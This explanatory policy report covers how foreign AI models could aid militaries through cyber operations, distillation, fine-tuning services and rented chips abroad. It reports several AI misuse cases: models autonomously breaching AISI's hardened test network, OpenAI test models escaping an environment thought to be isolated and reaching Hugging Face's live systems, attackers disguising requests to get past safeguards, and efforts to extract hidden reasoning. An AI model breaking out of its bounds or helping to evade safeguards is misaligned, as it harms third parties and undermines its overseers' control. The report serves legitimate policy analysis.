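The group's thefts from drone companies have the most direct military use. It copied whole mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts. It also stole the complete software development kit for a drone vision system and spent several days working out the system's design, parts and suppliers. An armed force might get more from the stolen kit than from asking a model to write similar software, because the manufacturer has already made the kit work.

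Less capable groups now work in similar ways, partly because anyone can download software that does much of what GTG-1002's software did. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. The group also searched continuously for unknown flaws in network equipment, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic calls this espionage but does not name a state body behind it.

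As in the weapons cases, Anthropic found no such activity on Fable or Mythos, whose hacking abilities reportedly prompted the US order of June 2026.

### What sets high-risk users apart

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) looked for patterns in 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They sorted 13,873 observed actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

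The score adds the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional cyber risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that a user who had built working malware would score above zero even with no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

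Most users wanted help with preparation. About 69% used Claude to develop tools, nearly always malware. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and this technique predicted high risk better than any other.

Technical skill, which investigators often use to judge how dangerous an attacker is, had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Each therefore accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Whether someone used the chat window, the API or Claude Code made no measurable difference either. GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude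 carry out one stage after another and choose what to do next.

The finding about live networks follows partly from how the score works, because someone who uses Claude inside a victim's network will tend to score higher for both the model's contribution and the impact. Guru and colleagues checked for a similar problem with technical skill by leaving it out, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. They report no such check for live work. The weak correlations are more useful to a provider, because they suggest that looking mainly for expertise or a wide range of techniques would miss many dangerous users.

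The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise. They selected only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the percentages may not hold for all cyber misuse of Claude. Because they anonymised the data, readers can't tell how many of the users worked for states.

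### Breaking into a hardened network for $168

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what the newest models can do in simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) gives the results for two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, its hardest network so far. AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would get through it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

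Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than the network AISI used in April, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Each model started on a machine that was connected to the network but had no login details. AISI told the model to gain administrator control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

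Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, after an unrelated fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve runs is a small sample, and 12 successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 75%, but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck.

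GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. In March, the NCSC reported that the best public models could complete just over half of a different simulated attack, at about £65 an attempt. Cost is therefore unlikely to deter a state from attempting such attacks on many networks.

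The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI used versions of the models without their safeguards against cyber misuse. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI security team monitored or responded to alarms. During a 15-hour run, an attentive team might have had time to notice the intruder and cut it off.

The models also started with more access than AISI had intended. An error in the simulated network's router let them reach protected internal systems, though without any passwords. A real attacker would normally have to break into the outward-facing machines first. The simulation also differed from real networks in smaller ways: one Windows protection was off because it did not work well there, the machines lacked the latest security updates, and the network had none of the cloud services that most organisations now use.

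The models were at a disadvantage because they had no internet access or human help, and AISI thinks a larger budget, better supporting software or human guidance could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which is probably what a state's hackers would most want to know.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the test network may be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. That seems fair. In August, Woodward and Rogoyski wrote that AI did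 not yet create access where basic security was sound. Zero Energy makes that claim harder to defend, though it is not a clean counterexample because of the router error.

An accident in July had already shown that such abilities can work outside a simulation. Several OpenAI models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment the company believed was isolated. They obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press reports that the models had "gone rogue", because the models had been told to find complex paths through a computer system and OpenAI had not reliably enforced any boundaries.

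### What a foreign customer gets

OpenAI said that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested a pre-release version of its model, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. A foreign army that opens an ordinary account gets the public version, which has stricter safeguards. Customers who want broader help with security work have to pass extra vetting.

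OpenAI tested its safeguards with requests designed to get forbidden cyber help past them. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of these, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% matters because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed would be:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%

Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses a request once will probably refuse a close variant, and repeated attempts may draw attention to the account. OpenAI has expanded its monitoring of users it flags as high risk and trained the model to refuse them a wider range of requests, including some with legitimate uses. An intrusion can take hundreds of calls to a model, so a customer who gets an occasional forbidden answer still lacks the uninterrupted help that the models gave in AISI's test.

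GTG-1002 partly avoided this problem because its operators made each step look like legitimate testing, but their sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to them. The safeguards OpenAI describes depend on how risky an account appears, so a foreign intelligence service that passes for an ordinary business would get the same help as one. It could also have its own hackers work alongside the model, which AISI's test did not allow.

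Other attackers never open an account with the provider. In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's explanation that attack software is widely available and that people combine it with cheap open models or illegal API resellers. The attacks exploited no new weaknesses. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* adds that the NCSC received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, though growing awareness may account for some of the increase. An attacker who uses a reseller may still run into the provider's safeguards, but one who runs an open-weight model can avoid them altogether. Haigh expects such models to match the Astra models' cyber abilities during 2027.

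## Training a military model on a foreign model's answers

An army that uses a foreign model has to show the provider its questions, some of which are secret. Distillation lets the army avoid sharing the secret ones. The army puts unclassified questions of the same kind to the foreign model, trains its own model on the answers, and puts the secret questions only to its own model, which can run on a closed network. Researchers call the stronger model the teacher and the model that learns from it the student.

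### From questions to a trained student

The clearest worked example is civilian. In *Distilled GPT for Source Code Summarization*, Su and McMillan (2023), two computer scientists at the University of Notre Dame, taught a small model to do one of the jobs of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, describing a piece of program code in a sentence. Their motive was much the same as an army's, because many organisations will not send their code to an outside company.

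They began with about 2.15 million questions, each a short piece of code from an open-source project with the same one-line instruction in front. They then collected GPT-3.5's answers over 30 days in June 2023, an average of about 50 calls a minute, day and night. They filtered the answers lightly, removing some 20,000 that were empty or not in English.

The student started as jam, an open model with 350 million parameters that had already been trained on 52 million pieces of code. Training it further on the questions and answers took ten and a half hours on a workstation. The finished student is 1/8,000 the size of Kimi K3 and runs on a single ordinary graphics card.

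Programmers then compared summaries from the two models without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-3.5's in 52% of cases and the student model's in 46%. In a smaller repeat, the figures were 56% and 43%. Differences in accuracy, completeness and concision were not statistically significant, but with 15 participants the study could have missed a modest gap.

Increasing the number of training answers from 170,000 to 2.15 million raised jam's score only from 40.7 to 44.8 on a standard measure of how closely the student's wording matched GPT-3.5's. StarCoder, an open model about 44 times larger, also scored 44.8 after training on just the 170,000 answers. An organisation with a larger student model may therefore need far fewer calls to the foreign model, though StarCoder's earlier training had also included much more code.

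### What the student copies

During training, the student reads a question and assigns a probability to the answer that the teacher gave. The software then adjusts the student's weights to raise that probability. Over the whole collection, it minimises

L = − Σ log p_student(answer | question)

where the sum runs over all the pairs of questions and answers. A model writes an answer one token at a time, so the logarithm for a whole answer is the sum of the logarithms for its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to L. At 90% it adds only 0.11.

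This version needs nothing but text, which is all that most customers of a closed model get. The teacher itself works with more. Before it writes each token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a developer who can see these numbers can train the student to match them all:

L_full = − Σ Σ p_teacher(token | context) × log p_student(token | context)

The inner sum is over the vocabulary, and the outer sum is over the positions in the answers. The context is the question and the answer so far.

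Suppose a teacher model names a vehicle from a description, giving "tank" a probability of 70%, "howitzer" 25% and "tractor" 5%. A student model trained only on the text learns "tank", while one trained on the probabilities also learns that "howitzer" was a reasonable guess and "tractor" a poor one. The documentation for EasyDistill, a software toolkit for distillation, calls training on text alone "black-box" and matching the probabilities "white-box", and recommends white-box training as the richer source of information.

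Providers usually hide the full probabilities, but a customer can estimate some of them by asking the same question repeatedly. If the model gives "tank" a probability of 70%, that answer should come up about 70 times in 100. Hiding the probabilities does not prevent distillation, but it makes it more expensive because the customer needs more calls.

Google researchers introduced the 2015 form of distillation for image and speech recognition. Toner (2026) explains in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the word now often just means having one model write training data for another. Helen Toner heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

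### Why developers want the reasoning

A student model trained only on a teacher model's final answers to hard problems learns little that helps it solve new ones. If the teacher also writes out its steps, the student can learn to copy each step. Developers call these written steps a chain of thought, which is valuable because reasoning is among the most expensive abilities to build from scratch.

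In *Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models Based on Chain of Thought*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on answers from a version of GPT-3.5 that they called through OpenAI's API. Four of the five researchers work at Xidian University in Xi'an, and the fifth works at a counter-terrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. The problems they used were arithmetic, dates, coin flips and similar puzzles, none of them military.

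The researchers first had the teacher model solve every training question step by step. They then sorted the questions into groups, picked from each group a representative question that the teacher had answered correctly, and showed the teacher these worked examples when they asked the questions again. On one set of addition and subtraction problems, the teacher's accuracy rose from 77% to 91%. Finally, they collected up to eight worked solutions for each question and trained several small student models on them.

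The eight training sets held 3,235 questions, so generating eight solutions per question would produce about 26,000 solutions. If a solution averaged 150 tokens, they would have cost about $8 at the price Li and colleagues paid, and the whole exercise would probably have cost less than $100.

On a puzzle about tracking swapped objects, the best student trained with the improved method scored 75%, compared with 63% for its teacher. On the four arithmetic sets, where the teacher scored between 79% and 98%, no student reached 20%. The students, which had at most 355 million parameters, learned puzzles that follow a fixed pattern but mostly failed to learn arithmetic. Li and colleagues' conclusion that small models can acquire excellent reasoning this way is therefore too generous.

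Providers now try to keep their models' original reasoning from customers. Anthropic gives customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead, and its September 2026 threat report describes how Chinese companies have tried to get the original. One company tested more than 12,000 requests. Most failed, but it used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

### What does not transfer

Toner stresses that distillation only speeds up or replaces some stages of training a model, and that nobody can use it to steal a whole one. The developer still needs a capable model to start from, along with chips and engineers.

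Skills outside the chosen questions may not transfer either. Su and McMillan warn against expecting a small student to do everything its teacher can, and their own student does only one task. But Anthropic reports from its own research, without giving figures, that a model distilled from a leading one can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the answers contain little about those subjects. Both can be true, because a large student may already have much of the relevant knowledge and need only better reasoning to use it, whereas a student with 350 million parameters has little knowledge to draw on.

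A military model trained on a foreign model's answers mostly does not acquire the foreign model's safeguards. The classifiers that screen those answers run on the provider's computers, and the developer of the military model has no reason to keep refusals in the training data. The military model therefore learns how the foreign model answers but seldom learns when it refuses.

A commercial teacher model also cannot supply an army's secret knowledge, such as its own radar signatures and procedures, because it was not trained on them. The army has to add this knowledge itself once the student model is on its own network.

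### The code summariser of Unit 96941

On 31 July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used answers from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train their own systems. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese academic papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, supplied more than 60 of them, and Reuters added about two dozen. Cheung had published his own study, *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (2026), the day before the Reuters report. The two reviews therefore rest largely on the same papers and count as one body of evidence.

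The best-known case is *Code summarization based on large model knowledge distillation* (2025), written by six researchers at Unit 96941 of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) in Beijing. The paper starts from the problem that programmers who want a tool like ChatGPT to explain their code have to send it to an untrusted third party. As an alternative, the researchers trained an open model with 350 million parameters on GPT-3.5's summaries of code, and they report that it did about as well as GPT-3.5. According to Reuters, the model they trained was a domestic one that would run entirely within Chinese military networks. There it could describe the PLA's own software to the people who maintain it without the code leaving those networks.

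Reuters also writes that the unit used GPT-3.5 to process sensitive military source code. That is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the work, since the researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. More probably, GPT-3.5 summarised ordinary code and only the student model was meant to process the sensitive code.

It is unclear whether the unit used GPT-3.5 directly. The abstract of its paper follows Su and McMillan's almost sentence for sentence, and the student has the same number of parameters as jam. Cheung quotes the paper as finding no significant difference in accuracy, completeness or concision, which the American study also found. Su and McMillan had published GPT-3.5's answers for others to use, so the unit could have trained its student on those without an OpenAI account. In that case, no check on OpenAI's customers would have stopped it. The "domestic"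 model could also be an American one that anybody can download. The researchers may equally have repeated the whole experiment themselves.

The two reviews also describe the researchers' unit, 96941, differently. Reuters calls it a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit. Cheung says it may belong to the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, because that force holds all the unit numbers beginning with 96. Both descriptions could be true, since a missile force could have an intelligence or cyber unit, but neither review settles the question.

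### Which papers used American models

Much of the military research on distillation involves no foreign provider. An engineer who needs a model small enough to run on a small chip can train it to imitate a larger one, and both models may be Chinese. Seven of the cases show how much this research varies.

| Institution | Purpose of the work | Role of American models |
|---|---|---|
| PLA Unit 96941 | Summarising code on military networks | GPT-3.5's answers trained the student |
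| Xidian University and a People's Armed Police laboratory | Solving arithmetic and logic puzzles | GPT-3.5's answers trained the students |
| North University of China | Sorting text for social media monitoring | Claude 3 Haiku wrote training data |
| National University of Defense Technology | Analysing live video on board drones | None named |
| Academy of Military Sciences | Recognising targets in simulated operations at sea | None named |
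| Institute of China Electronics Technology Group, a state company | Picking out faces with street cameras | Apparently none; the teacher seems to be Chinese |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | Hiding commands in pictures of tanks and warships | GPT-4o and two Claude versions were the test subjects |

The drone and maritime projects are the closest to combat in the table, but Reuters names no American model in either. The drone researchers shrank an image-processing model so that an aircraft could keep navigating and help choose targets after losing contact with its operators. The maritime researchers ran target recognition on tactical hardware in a simulation with drones, ships and unmanned submarines. Both projects show that the PLA wants small models that work at the front, but not that it got them from American companies.

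The projects that used answers from American models produced a tool for programmers, a set of puzzle solvers and a text classifier. The classifier has the clearest security use. Reuters says the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, proposed using it to monitor and moderate social media. Anthropic told Reuters that it does not offer Claude commercially in China.

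Cheung's notes 9, 10 and 13 cite the wrong papers. The note for the tank and warship experiment cites a paper on watermarks, the note for watermarks cites one on text classification, and the note for the classifier cites the paper on hidden commands. Readers can match them correctly from the titles. Another problem affects Cheung's argument. He cites a paper from the University of Science and Technology of China as a case where concealing a model's origins was an explicit goal. Judging by its title, that paper is about backdoors in federated learning, in which several parties train one model without pooling their data. There, distillation helps to hide a participant's tampering, which is unrelated to where the model came from.

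Not all military developers used a hosted model. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes ChatBIT, a model for military questions and answers. The team, which included researchers from the Academy of Military Sciences, started from Llama and trained it on about 100,000 dialogue records they had gathered online. The US company Meta lets people download Llama's weights, so it had no account it could close to cut off the team's access.

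Most of the papers are also out of date. Cheung points out that Chinese journals take one or two years to publish, so the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024. He sensibly considers them a minimum for what the PLA can do now, but its current level remains unknown. The papers can't show how common distillation is in Chinese military research, because Cheung and Reuters selected them for dealing with it.

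### Commercial firms and their millions of calls

Chinese AI companies have distilled American models on a far larger scale than the military papers describe. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of making more than 16 million calls to Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

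That is an average of about 670 calls per account, which is very few. One account on the lowest standard plan for Claude Fable 5.2 could collect 670 answers of 1,000 tokens each in about seven minutes without exceeding the plan's limits. The number of calls probably varied between accounts, many of which belonged to resellers who mixed the companies' requests with other customers'.

Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

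By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic had attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies, and Alibaba had by far the highest count. The counts below are minimums.

| Company | Calls reported in February 2026 | Calls reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None reported | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
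| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu, also called Z.ai | None reported | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None reported | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. The table does not rank the companies by effort per day, because the periods differ.

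At its peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly three million calls a day from more than 3,500 accounts. It could gather more answers in a day than Su and McMillan did in a month. Anthropic says Alibaba collected Claude's written-out reasoning and used it to train several versions of its own Qwen models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba shifted its traffic to another.

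Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, passing off the answers as their own models' work, and keeping them for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests.

The US government's accusations go further than Anthropic's. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory of 8 September, the NSA (signals intelligence), CISA (cyber defence) and the FBI (federal police) accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The agencies say the companies have done this since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude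 Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

Some of the dates in the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI are inconsistent. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these came out in August and September 2025, so DeepSeek can't have used them to train the original R1, which it released that January. Later versions of V3 may explain why they are listed.

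### From the companies to the Chinese army

The findings on the six companies concern commercial models for coding, mathematics, writing and customer service. They are relevant to the PLA only if it uses these companies' models and if what those models learned from American models' answers makes a difference to that use.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, cites dozens of PLA procurement contracts, documented by the Jamestown Foundation, for systems built on DeepSeek models. It also quotes US officials who say that DeepSeek has willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025 for advancing China's military modernisation. Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the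 PLA used models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud, as well as from OpenAI and Meta. The PLA can download and use open-weight models without the developer's cooperation.

No published case shows an American model's answers being used to train a Chinese commercial model that then improved a military system. The closest case may be Zhipu's. Anthropic reports that Zhipu, before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, gave hacking exercises to another American company's top model and collected the solutions. Zhipu had first tried Claude Fable but gave up because of its safeguards. Hacking skills would interest an army, but Anthropic does not report that any army received them.

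Anthropic found one user it considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA among the requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude. The user loaded camera records about a single individual into what appeared to be Kimi and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside PLA facilities. Because Moonshot forwarded the request, the surveillance data reached an American company even though the user had not chosen an American model. DeepSeek similarly exposed live passwords for a Russian government database when it forwarded the requests of a technician who worked with data from a defence agency.

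### How much of China's progress comes from distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. Anthropic wrote in February that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on what the companies had extracted. Cheung considers distillation important but not decisive. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the primary reason Chinese developers keep up, and credits their own innovation, among other things.

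The three agencies infer the importance of distillation from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how badly the companies wanted the answers but are only indirect evidence of how much their models gained. The volume of answers is small compared with the rest of a model's training text. If Alibaba's 151 million calls returned 1,000 tokens each, they produced about 113 billion words, whereas Toner puts the text used to train a leading model at several trillion. But volume is also a poor guide to how much a model gained, because a modest amount of good reasoning late in training can change a model a great deal. Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer calls than these companies made.

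Models' answers about who made them are another kind of evidence. Cheung cites a study led by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in which Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its creator. This suggests training on another model's answers, but the evidence is weak because the web is full of text copied from chatbots, and a model can pick up such phrases there.

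A proper test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the American answers. Only the companies could do this with their own models, and they have little reason to publish the result. Just Security concedes that outsiders can hardly measure the gain. Toner's view seems the most reasonable on the public evidence, but she testified in April, before Alibaba's largest campaign, and the agencies may have unpublished information. Those who think distillation helps most also have policies to defend. Anthropic, for example, argues that distillation strengthens the case for limiting China's access to chips, because distilling at scale also requires advanced chips.

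China rejects the accusations. According to Reuters, it accuses Washington of AI "hegemonism" and says American companies have done similar things. Moonshot denied in late July that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and attributed the model to its own innovations. Anthropic and the three agencies published their more detailed accusations later, in September. China's foreign ministry and the PLA did not answer Reuters' questions about the military papers.

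Chinese military researchers have started to worry about their own models being copied. In a January 2026 paper that Reuters found, researchers at the PLA's Army Engineering University warned that an outsider could reconstruct a model's abilities from its public answers, and proposed ways to mask the information those answers reveal.

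## Fine-tuning services and rented chips abroad

Training a military model takes computers as well as examples, and the computers can also be in another country. An army can upload its examples to a foreign company that does the training, or it can rent the chips and run the training itself. Either way, it can use hardware that export rules may stop it from buying.

### How a fine-tuning service works

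Suppose an army wants a model to sort intercepted radio messages into twelve categories. It uploads a file of several thousand messages, each labeled with the correct category, to a provider. The provider trains one of its own models on the file, and the army's software then calls the adapted version.

Providers can offer this cheaply because the training usually changes very little of the model. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. In a common method known as low-rank adaptation, each original matrix W stays as it was, and the training produces two much smaller matrices, B and A, that correct it:

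W_adapted = W + B × A

If W has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million numbers. B might have 8,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 8,000 columns, so together they contain 256,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. A provider can therefore store separate corrections for thousands of customers alongside one copy of the model. The corrections do nothing without W, so even a customer who had the corrections for a closed model could not run the adapted version elsewhere.

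The drawback of these fine-tuning services for an army is that it has to upload a file of training examples. Several thousand sorted messages reveal what the army intercepts and which messages it considers important, whereas a single call to a model reveals only one question. The army could upload invented messages instead, but a model trained on those would probably do worse on real ones.

The provider can screen a customer's training file with classifiers and refuse the job. It can also test the fine-tuned model before giving the customer access, which is worth doing because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples look harmless, and it can monitor every call to the model afterwards. Screening works less well when the examples also have civilian uses. A few thousand labelled photographs of trucks, for example, could come from a haulage company or from a team that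 builds targeting software.

### Renting the chips instead

A customer that rents chips brings its own data, software and model, which is often open-weight. When the training ends, it takes the weights home. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, describes the usual arrangement, in which non-Chinese companies own and run data centres in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and Chinese companies lease the Nvidia chips inside.

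Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the Chinese company Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to lease 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or about $80,000 a chip. Tencent also has a deal with the US company Oracle for 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*.

The data centre's operator knows who signed the contract, how many chips the customer is renting and for how long. It can also measure how much electricity the chips use and how much data passes between them. Steady, heavy traffic among hundreds of chips suggests a training run, but the traffic looks the same whether the model is learning to recommend products or to recognise radars. Operators don't normally read their customers' files, and some newer chips can encrypt the data so that even the machine's owner can't read it. An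 operator that becomes suspicious can do little except end the rental.

Managed platforms fall between fine-tuning services and rented chips. The cloud company runs the machines and the training software, while the customer chooses the model and the data. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on a bill before the US Senate, warns that a law covering only bare machines would miss customers who train on managed platforms.

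### What the Chinese military has asked for

The best public evidence of military demand comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the PLA published over three years. In hundreds of them, the PLA requested advanced US-designed AI hardware.

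Most of these requests are for chips to install on the PLA's own premises. In May 2025, for example, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which US rules ban from sale to China. The laboratory wanted to run DeepSeek and Alibaba models for research on how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors.

Several of the documents are requests for cloud computing instead. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. If a core hour means one hour on one core of an ordinary processor, as it usually does, the request comes to about 1,140 cores running for a year, which ten or twenty modern servers could supply. The supplier could have been a Chinese company with chips in China, so the request is not evidence that the unit wanted to rent abroad.

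The Carnegie Endowment counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. "State-linked" is much broader than "military", though, and the count includes attempts to get access whether or not they succeeded. McFaul and Bresnick say their own documents can't show how widely the PLA uses US chips. *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, cites procurement records showing that a Chinese university with deep ties to the PLA bought Nvidia's H200 chips in October 2026, although the university was on a US export blacklist.

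Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that the PLA can't rely on American chips for security reasons. The requests show that parts of the PLA want them anyway, though many of the documents also require domestic technology. His argument is stronger for rented chips, because a foreign operator can switch them off and an army would have to send its data to that operator.

The PLA probably gains more from chips that Chinese companies rent abroad than from any it rents itself. A company can train a general model on rented chips and release the weights, which the PLA can then download. McFaul and Bresnick found requests for systems built on commercial models, including one from August 2025 for translation, flight path analysis and image comparison, and another for controlling a group of unmanned vehicles. Both requests name DeepSeek, but Jacobs reports that DeepSeek had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips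 to keep training inside China. Rented chips may therefore have contributed less to these systems than to ones built on Alibaba's models.

### How much rented compute adds

IAPS estimates that the compute China reportedly rents adds at least 60% to its own supply in 2026, based on a calculation in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). If Chinese companies rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, and that adds 60%, their other compute must be equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. Calling 60% a minimum is a strong claim, because the 670,000 figure is an assumption drawn from press reports.

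Later estimates give a smaller boost. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports one by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives another, from a new model that replaced ChinaTalk's April estimate of more than a third. The last column of the table follows from the other figures.

| Estimate | Rented (H100 equivalents) | Total including rented | Rented share | Boost to the rest |
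|---|---|---|---|---|
| King and IAPS | 670,000 | 1.8 million | 38% | 60% |
| Institute for Progress | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% | 28% |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | No figure used here | No figure used here | About 20% | About 25% |

The Institute for Progress estimates a higher number of rented chips than King, but less than half the relative boost to China's compute. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much compute China has at home, including smuggled and domestic chips, which are hard for outsiders to count. ChinaTalk also thinks rented chips matter more than their share of the total chip count, because they are in larger clusters than China's domestic chips. It estimates that rented chips provide a third of China's compute suitable for training the most advanced models.

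### The rule of November 2026

US rules already restricted the sale of advanced chips to Chinese companies, wherever they operated. Those restrictions did not cover renting the same chips in a third country, and Carnegie Endowment described such rentals in May 2026 as neither clandestine nor illicit. In November, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on civilian goods with military uses, moved to restrict them with an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule applies while BIS is still collecting comments.

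Reports differ on when BIS's interim final rule on remote GPU access took effect. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* says it took effect immediately on 16 November. The official text says it takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, which was set for 19 November, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that date.

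The rule controls the chips rather than the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence to ship advanced chips if it knows they will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of compute to companies from certain countries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists them as Macau and 24 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Yemen. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

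An operator may need a licence even if it bought its chips lawfully for other customers. If a data centre in Norway serves local banks and later rents enough of its chips to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as a transfer within Norway, although nobody has moved the chips.

The rule also covers the customers of a data centre's customers. A licence may be needed when a data centre rents chips to, for example, a Japanese firm that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. In principle, the rule could also apply to a fine-tuning service that uses enough chips outside the United States.

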